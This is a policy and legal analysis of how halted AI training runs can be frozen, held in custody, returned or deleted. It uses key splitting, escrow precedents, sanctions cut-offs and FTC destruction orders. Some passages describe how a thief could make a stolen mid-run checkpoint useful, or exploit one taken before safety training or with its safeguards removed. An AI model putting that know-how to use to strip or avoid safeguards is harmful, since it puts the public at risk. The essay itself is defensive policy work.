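A finished model is an attractive target for theft because its owner has already paid for the expensive training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, points out that a competitor could run stolen weights or train them further at negligible extra cost. A half-trained model needs more work before it is useful, but often less than the term "half-trained" suggests.

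DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted a formula for how a language model's prediction error, or loss *L*, falls with the number of weights *N* and training tokens *D*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of 2.37 after 14 billion tokens, 2.08 after 140 billion, 1.97 at the halfway point of 700 billion, and 1.94 after the full 1.4 trillion. The last tenth of training lowers the loss by only about 0.005.

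The formula overestimates the quality of checkpoints from the middle of a run, because developers make each update smaller near the end and the model improves noticeably as they do. A thief could do the same. Hägele and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short "cooldown" of this kind from a mid-run checkpoint produces roughly the same loss as a run planned to end there. The thief would need a cluster, but for much less time than the original developer did.

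Loss also doesn't reveal large jumps in particular skills. The Allen Institute for AI finished training a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on a short stage of carefully chosen data, less than a twentieth the size of the first stage. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a competition mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71%.

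A run that stops just before these later stages therefore lacks much of what makes the final model useful. Those stages have also become more expensive. A thief who took Reflection's model just before its reinforcement learning would have to spend about $19 million, at $2.74 an hour, to repeat that stage, and would also need the training tasks and code.

| When the run stops | What a thief gets | What the thief still needs |
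|---|---|---|
| In the first tenth | A weak model, probably worse than free ones | Almost the whole run |
| Late in the first stage | Most of a base model (one that continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions) | A cooldown and all the later training |
| During reinforcement learning | A capable model, perhaps without refusals | Little or nothing |
| During fine-tuning for a dangerous task | Possibly the most dangerous version | Little or nothing |

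Nobody needs to steal a checkpoint that performs worse than a free model already online, so an early checkpoint of an ordinary model is worth very little. A checkpoint from an exceptionally large run could outperform the free models well before the run is halfway done.

The danger of frozen weights can also differ from their commercial value. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could be commercially worthless and still deserve the strictest custody. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and redistribute it. If the run stopped before safety training, the thief wouldn't need to remove any safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies protect internal models without safeguards more strongly than their released ones, and a run that stops during fine-tuning can produce an internal model without safeguards.

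The evidence package may be worth more than the weights, because its code, settings and logs contain the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's heads. The custodian should encrypt the package separately, so that someone who needs to test the model doesn't automatically get the methods too.

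### Six ways to hold a frozen model

| Custodian | How it works | Who could misuse it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | The provider blocks access and keeps the files and key | Its staff, or anyone who pressures it | The provider deletes, copies or neglects the files |
| Customer-held key | The provider stores files it can't read | The customer, if it has another copy | The customer loses, destroys or withholds the key |
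| Split key | Several parties must cooperate to open the files | Parties that collude | Too many parties lose their shares or refuse to cooperate |
| Escrow agent | A neutral company follows agreed release rules | The agent's staff | Weak security, unclear rules or unpaid fees |
| Court | A judge controls access, usually through someone else | Officials or experts with access | Delay and poor technical security |
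| Government laboratory | Officials store the model in a secure facility | The government | The investigation becomes a way to acquire the model |

Leaving everything with the provider is the cheapest and quickest option, and it avoids moving the files. It suits a payment dispute that will end in a week. It is a poor option if the provider accuses the customer of misuse, because the provider then holds both the evidence and the customer's secrets, and has an interest in being proved right.

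Letting the customer hold the encryption key protects the secrets but also lets the customer block the investigation. The provider can add a second layer of encryption with a key that the customer doesn't hold. Reading a copy taken from the provider's storage then requires both keys, so neither keyholder can do it alone. The customer can still destroy its own key or use a copy it has already downloaded.

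Splitting the second key reduces the dependence on any one party. In the standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number *s*. To make a key that any two of three people can recover, software picks a random number *a* and a large prime *p*, and computes points on a line:

f(x) = s + a·x (mod p)

The three people receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two of these points are enough to work out the line and therefore *s*, which is f(0), but one point alone reveals nothing about *s*.

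Suppose that during a freeze each holder independently has a 1% chance of misusing its share and a 5% chance of losing it. With one holder, those are the chances of misuse and loss for the model. If any two of three shares can open the model, the chance of misuse falls to 0.03% and the chance of permanent loss to 0.7%. Requiring all three shares makes misuse almost impossible but raises the chance of losing the model to 14%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since one court order or software flaw could affect every holder.

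For a commercial dispute, the customer, the provider and a neutral party could each hold one share of the decryption key. If the model is dangerous, the customer and provider shouldn't be able to decrypt the files without the neutral party's share, so that party needs a backup of it. The provider also has to re-encrypt the files with the new key and delete the old copies, because splitting a key doesn't protect copies that somebody can already read.

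The US government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key, so that police could listen in with legal authority. Critics distrusted the scheme because both halves belonged to the same government. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption without giving police access, and the scheme was never widely adopted. A split key for weights should have holders with different interests, and outsiders should test the software before anyone relies on it.

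RAND's SL5 measures also count against any recovery scheme, because they ban alternative ways of retrieving a key, which an attacker could use as well as the owner. But a frozen model needs some recovery route if anyone is ever to return or examine it. The custodian can at least keep the key shares offline and combine them only on a disconnected machine with witnesses present.

Software escrow is a more successful precedent. A software supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent to protect a customer that depends on the software in case the supplier goes bankrupt. The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release the code to the customer. When the customer claims that one has occurred, the agent usually tells the supplier, which often has ten business days to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or court decides. Good agents also test whether the deposited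 code builds into working software.

A provider and customer could copy most of this before a run starts. They could name the agent, set the grounds for freezing or releasing the model, and test that the deposited checkpoint loads. But ordinary escrow is meant to give someone access to the code, while escrow for a dangerous model may have to keep everyone out. The security of an agent used to storing source code may also be far below SL3. Without a recognised standard for checkpoint custody, a customer can't rely on a certificate to choose an agent.

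Courts are better at deciding who gets a model than at storing it. Hackers have compromised the US federal courts' electronic filing system, and in January 2021 the courts began requiring highly sensitive documents to be filed on paper or kept on a standalone computer. A judge can appoint a neutral expert and leave the files where they are. If the key to the model is split into shares, the judge could also hold the essential share or assign it to someone else.

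A government laboratory may offer the strongest physical security. OpenAI set some precedent for putting commercial weights in one when it agreed in January 2025 to deploy a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But a government that holds a rival country's best model, or an unusually good cyber weapon, will be tempted to use it. Government security can also fail, and RAND gives examples of breaches at American intelligence agencies. Foreign customers would probably regard government custody as confiscation, and it could trigger the compensation claims described earlier.

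For most halts, it is probably best to leave the encrypted files with the provider, take them offline and split the second key. That way nobody has to transport the model, and the provider can't open it alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly favours keeping weights in a few places where another party can verify the security, including protection against insiders. The government laboratory makes sense mainly for a model that would be seriously dangerous if stolen and that a state is likely to try to steal.

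### Why a freeze needs an end date

The risk of theft grows with the time the weights are kept and the number of copies. If a custodian has a 2% chance of losing the model to a thief each year, the chance is 0.5% over 90 days but almost 10% over five years. With three separate copies at the same risk, the chance that at least one is stolen over five years is 26%. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has the data to estimate the real figure.

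The yearly risk may also grow. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A connected storage system that nobody updates could become unsafe within a day. Offline storage avoids much of this problem. The model will also become less valuable as better ones appear, but a model trained to do something dangerous may stay dangerous for much longer.

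Guarding a model costs far more than the few hundred dollars a month it takes to store a checkpoint. Keeping one security specialist on duty at all hours takes about five people, or $1 million a year if each costs $200,000. A large provider can share that team among many customers, but a small provider or an escrow agent may not be able to.

The customer has the strongest complaint. It may not have been found guilty of anything, yet a freeze can make it lose its product and its investors and eventually put it out of business. An agency or provider could use that pressure to extract a settlement it would never win in court. Freezing a model does more harm than blocking a bank account, because the model earns nothing and goes out of date, while American sanctions rules generally require the bank to pay interest on blocked money.

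Even so, blocked accounts show that an open-ended freeze can end badly. In February 2006, the US Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to terrorism. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the Treasury had violated the charity's constitutional rights, including by freezing the assets without a warrant. The charity later settled with the government and closed.

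British money-laundering law offers a better model, in which a private custodian takes the first step. A bank that suspects a customer reports the transaction to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal stops the transaction for 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 additional days. Before each extension, the judge must be satisfied that investigators are working diligently and need more time.

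A freeze on weights could follow the same pattern with slightly longer periods, because examining a training run is slow. The provider would give its reasons within a week, unless a court allowed secrecy, and list every copy and everyone with access. An independent decision-maker would review the freeze after 30 days. The freeze would lapse after 90 days, the period covered by an American preservation letter, unless whoever wanted it showed new grounds to renew it. After a year, only a criminal charge or a specific finding of danger would justify keeping the weights frozen.

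These limits could reward a guilty customer for stalling, for example by refusing to produce a key. The decision-maker should be able to pause the limits while the customer is causing the delay. Some investigations will also take longer for legitimate reasons, especially if investigators have to find a large cluster to repeat part of the training. Investigators can explain this at a renewal hearing, where the customer can ask for something less than a total freeze, such as supervised use of the model inside the custodian's facility.

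The more serious objection is that a deadline might make a dangerous model available again because an official missed a hearing. The rules can prevent this by requiring the decision-maker to choose, before the freeze ends, what happens to the files. If the official misses the hearing, the model could stay locked for a few more days at the agency's expense, not the customer's.

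## When should the weights be handed back, and when deleted?

When a freeze ends, either the customer gets the weights back or someone deletes them. Both choices are hard to reverse, because a provider can't recall a model the customer has copied elsewhere, and nobody can restore one after the last copy is gone.

### The case for handing them back

The customer usually has the best claim to the files, because it paid for the run and its contract normally lets it keep the rights to the result. The provider has little reason to want the model, but if it refuses to return the files, the customer can lose a $79 million run that it could otherwise have moved for about $530,000.

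Mistaken halts, like the one Railway reported, strengthen this argument, because returning the files before the model is out of date repairs most of the damage.

Providers also benefit from handing over the files and deleting their own copies, because they no longer have to guard a valuable model or deal with the lenders and copyright owners who want something done with it. Their other customers will also notice how they behave. Heim and colleagues warn that many countries need to adopt oversight through compute providers, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. A provider known for keeping its customers' models would give developers another reason to leave.

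### The case against

A customer that gets its latest checkpoint back can continue the run with another provider. If the first provider halts a 60-day run on day 54, the second only has to supply the last six days. The second provider will see only a short run in its records and may not realise how large the model's training was in total.

Whether it matters that a halted run can continue elsewhere depends on why it was halted. A provider that wants to be paid, or wants no part in a project it objects to, gets what it wants even if the run continues. But if a regulator ordered the halt to keep a dangerous model from being finished, moving the run elsewhere means the halt only delayed the model.

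Refusing to return the files may achieve nothing, because a careful customer will already have copies. The provider can partly check this without opening any files, since its traffic and billing records should show whether terabytes have left its network. Compressed weights alone are much smaller than a full checkpoint, so their transfer would be harder to spot. If the records show no large transfer, the provider probably has the only copy, and its decision to return or delete the files matters a great deal to both sides.

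### Conditions on a return

| Condition | When it fits | Who should decide whether the customer has met it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unpaid bill | The provider, or a court if the customer disputes the bill | The customer may have to pay a bill that is wrong |
| Government licence | Sanctions or export controls | The licensing agency | Long delays |
| Safety review | A model that may be dangerous | An independent evaluator | A half-trained model is hard to judge |
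| Notice to other providers | Misuse that could continue elsewhere | The provider that halted the run | A false warning could ruin the customer |

A good way to handle a billing dispute would be to let the customer deposit the disputed amount with a neutral party and download its checkpoints the same day. Shipping law works similarly when a creditor has a ship arrested over a debt. The owner can usually free the ship by posting a bond, and a court decides later who gets the money.

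A safety review is harder because the reviewer has to judge what the model could become with more training, and may have to fine-tune a copy before testing it. A review can also clear only some of the files. If the customer added dangerous biological data in the seventh week, the provider could return the checkpoints from before that week and keep the later ones. This helps a customer that added the data by mistake, but a customer that meant to build a dangerous model could add it again.

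American law probably allows a provider to warn its competitors about a customer. The Stored Communications Act lets providers give customer records, though not the contents of files, to anyone except a government body. A provider could therefore reveal who the customer is and how many accelerator-hours it used, unless the contract forbids this. The USA PATRIOT Act shields banks from liability when they follow its procedures to warn each other about suspected money laundering, but compute providers have no equivalent protection. If providers agreed to refuse a customer, they could also face an antitrust claim.

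The provider can enforce these conditions only before the handover. A customer could promise to keep the returned model secure or never to finish training it, but the provider would have no technical way to enforce that promise and could only sue if the customer broke it. It would be safer to send the files directly to another provider that has agreed to block downloads until the dispute is over.

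### Two cut-offs in 2025

In 2025, Microsoft cut off two customers in disputes that show opposite problems with notice. Neither was training a large model, as far as anyone has reported, but both kept important data with Microsoft.

The first was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, although neither US nor Indian law required it to, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Reuters' sources dated the cut-off to a Tuesday, apparently 22 July, but The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives the day as Monday.

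Nayara complained that it couldn't access its data even though it had fully paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It turned to Rediff, an Indian email service, which couldn't recover the old messages.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft continue the service. Nobody appeared for Microsoft on 28 July, and the judge set a hearing for two days later, according to the court's order in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). Microsoft restored the service on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. In a second order, the judge closed the case because the service was back, left every argument open and allowed Nayara to file again. That order contains no decision in Nayara's favour, although Nayara announced that the court had made one.

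In a clearer ruling in September 2026, the same court ordered the Indian arm of SAP, a German software company, to restore Nayara's services and held that suspending them abruptly after the EU sanctions was a breach of contract (Jha, 2026, *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*). A provider that follows one country's sanctions can therefore still breach a contract in another.

Nayara got its data back from Microsoft after about eight days. An eight-day halt on the 20,000-accelerator cluster would cost about $10.5 million in idle time, though checkpoints in network storage would survive. With a few days' notice, Nayara could have copied its files, and Microsoft had no apparent reason to prevent this unless the sanctions required it. Most AI developers would have less influence than Nayara, which has about 8% of India's oil refining capacity.

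In the second case, the customer had plenty of time. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

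By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian story, cites unnamed sources who said that up to 8,000 TB had been held in a Dutch data centre. They said the unit moved the data in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment.

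If the figure is right, the unit moved as much data as 570 of the 14 TB checkpoints, so a model's size won't stop a determined customer from moving it elsewhere. The article alone gave the unit enough warning. Microsoft then took 50 days to act, probably in part because it refused to open the customer's files and worked from its own financial records, internal documents and messages. A provider that investigated a training run in the same way would need to block large downloads when the investigation began.

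The cut-off still achieved Microsoft's stated aim. Smith wrote that the company doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it stopped providing these services to the unit. But the cut-off didn't help the people who had been recorded, because another company could now host the recordings.

Microsoft also disabled only certain subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. If a customer keeps each project in a separate subscription, a provider can more easily halt one run without cutting off access to the others.

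A provider can block downloads and deletion before it gives notice, so the customer can't remove the files. It can then explain its reasons and hear the customer's reply while the run continues. In an ordinary payment dispute, it doesn't need the block.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models because of how the companies obtained or used data. One was Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever and used some of its users' photos to develop face recognition.

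According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users by implying that face recognition was off unless they switched it on. It was on by default for many users, who couldn't turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

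The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC approved the final order on 6 May 2021 (Singer and Goodyear, 2021, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*).

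The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of intellectual property developed from such data. But a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook data, already covered algorithms. Later orders applied the remedy more widely:

| Company | Year | What it allegedly did | What it had to destroy |
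|---|---|---|---|
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Used schoolchildren's data for advertising without valid consent | Models built on data it had collected without consent |
| Ring | 2023 | Let staff watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on them without consent | Videos it had reviewed unlawfully and models derived from them |
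| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

All of these companies settled, so the FTC didn't have to prove its allegations at trial. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to judicial review. The FTC only had to find "reason to believe" that the company had broken the law. The WW settlement also needed a judge's approval because the government had filed that case in federal court.

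If a developer refused to settle, the FTC would have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, or a violation of a specific law such as the children's privacy law, and then justify destroying the model as a remedy. No court appears to have decided whether the FTC could justify that remedy, so these orders are weak support for deleting a halted model over the customer's objection.

Under American copyright law, a court can impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending, but it can order their destruction only as part of a final judgment. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in December 2023.

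The words "in whole or in part" could require deleting the entire model from a large training run because of one unlawful dataset among hundreds. Some checkpoints might be kept, though. If the customer introduced the dataset in the second month, it developed the first month's checkpoints without that data and could resume training from the last of them. If it had mixed the data evenly through the run, almost every checkpoint would have to be deleted.

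The orders target the developer because it made the promises, collected the data and knows which models were trained on that data. A provider that only stores the files has done none of this and usually can't tell which models are affected. But the Everalbum order also binds anyone who knows of it and is in "active concert or participation" with the company, a phrase from the federal rule on injunctions. That would cover a provider that helped to hide a copy, but probably not one that only left the files in place. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a website host was not bound by an injunction against users who had posted defamatory statements, because the host had done nothing to help them after the injunction was issued.

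Normally the developer deletes its files itself or tells the provider to. If a halt locks it out, it would have to swear to a deletion that only the provider could carry out. The deadlines may also differ. Everalbum had 90 days, while Google Cloud allows itself up to 180 days to finish deleting a customer's data, so a developer could swear on day 90 that a model was gone while a copy remained in the provider's backups. The Rite Aid order partly addressed this problem by requiring the company to tell other holders to delete their copies.

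### How to delete a model

An ordinary delete command may only remove the record of where a file is stored and leave the data on the disk. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes three stronger methods. Clearing a disk, usually by overwriting it with normal commands, prevents simple recovery. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the disk usable. The third method is to destroy the disk, for example by melting or burning it.

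Overwriting doesn't work well on the flash drives that AI clusters commonly use, because these drives keep spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach. The July 2025 draft of Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory, where the user can reach only 900 GB and old data may survive in the rest. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, which adds very little protection.

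In cloud storage, the customer can't reach the physical drives, and the provider won't destroy a drive that also holds other customers' files, so cryptographic erasure may be the only practical method. It typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the files are, and it can erase one customer's data from a shared drive if each customer has a separate key.

Erasing weights by destroying their encryption key works only if the customer or provider encrypted the files before first storing them. If somebody saved a readable checkpoint and encrypted it later, traces of the readable version may remain. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, including backups and copies encrypted with another key. The encrypted files stay on the disk, so anyone who breaks the encryption can still read the weights.

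NIST published the final guidelines in September 2025, with more advice on destroying keys and on when keys can be managed outside the storage device. NIST still warns against relying on cryptographic erasure if somebody has backed up the key or placed it in escrow, according to BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software.

This warning applies to the split keys that suit a freeze. If any two of three shares can open the model, at least two holders have to destroy their shares and every backup, and everyone else has to trust that they did.

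Cloud storage has safeguards against accidental deletion that also slow deliberate deletion. AWS's key service waits 7 to 30 days before destroying an encryption key, and the customer can cancel during that time. If storage keeps earlier versions of files, deleting a checkpoint may only hide it. If the provider has put evidence in locked storage that nobody can overwrite, it may have to wait until the lock expires before deleting it, although it can destroy the encryption key sooner.

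### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

A provider can show that it followed a deletion procedure, but it can't prove that no copy survives. The NIST guidelines call for a certificate that identifies the device, the method, the tool, and the people who did the work and checked it. Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year, and the FTC said it would publish the report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

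The provider can use the list of hashes from the start of the halt to search its storage for exact copies and account for every copy in the custody record. But the search could miss a model that somebody had compressed or trained for one more step.

The provider's certificate also can't cover copies the provider never held, such as one on an employee's laptop or with a joint developer. Only the customer can give a sworn statement about those, and a customer that wants to keep its model has a reason to lie. An investigator can compare the customer's statement with the provider's traffic records and interview the customer's staff, who may know about copies missing from those records.

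### Deleting or waiting

Deletion destroys evidence, possibly including evidence that would clear the customer. The Everalbum order handled this by letting the company keep whatever it needed for pending litigation or another legal duty. The company had to list what it kept and why, then delete it and swear to the deletion within 30 days after the duty ended.

Investigators could also test the model before deletion and keep only the results. American drug agencies similarly destroy most of a large seizure and keep samples. That works for drugs because a sample has the same chemistry as the rest, but a few shards of a checkpoint show almost nothing about what the whole model can do. The defence would have to run its own tests before deletion, and nobody could run new ones afterwards.

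The customer may also win its appeal after the model has been deleted. Compensation might then cover some of the loss, but it wouldn't restore the model. Suppose the appeal takes 90 days, the customer has a 5% chance of winning, and repeating the run would cost $79 million. Deleting the model immediately then has an expected cost of about $4 million, so waiting is worthwhile if keeping the model for those 90 days costs less than that.

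Keeping it carries a 0.5% risk of theft over the same period, assuming 2% a year as before. If the model is dangerous in the 95% of cases where the customer loses, the two expected costs are equal when a theft would do about $830 million in damage, and waiting is better below that threshold. If offline storage cut the risk of theft by 90%, the threshold would rise to about $8.3 billion. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the model's value as evidence, which is another reason to wait.

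The main reply is that some models could do so much damage that even a tiny risk of theft is too high. Smallpox is probably the closest precedent. After the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978 and killed a medical photographer, countries gave up or destroyed their samples until only two official collections remained, in the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying those by June 1999, but it has repeatedly postponed the date, partly because some scientists still want the virus for research on vaccines and drugs. In 2014, staff at a government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom, apparently from the 1950s.

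The argument for deletion is strongest when tests have shown that a model is extremely dangerous, the provider has the only copy, and nobody can store it securely. That combination should be rare, because a single copy is easier to guard than several. If other copies exist, deleting one leaves much of the danger in place.

The customer could also train the model again if it kept the code and data. An order to destroy a dangerous model would therefore have to cover the parts of the code and dataset that made it dangerous, but investigators would most want to keep those same parts as evidence.
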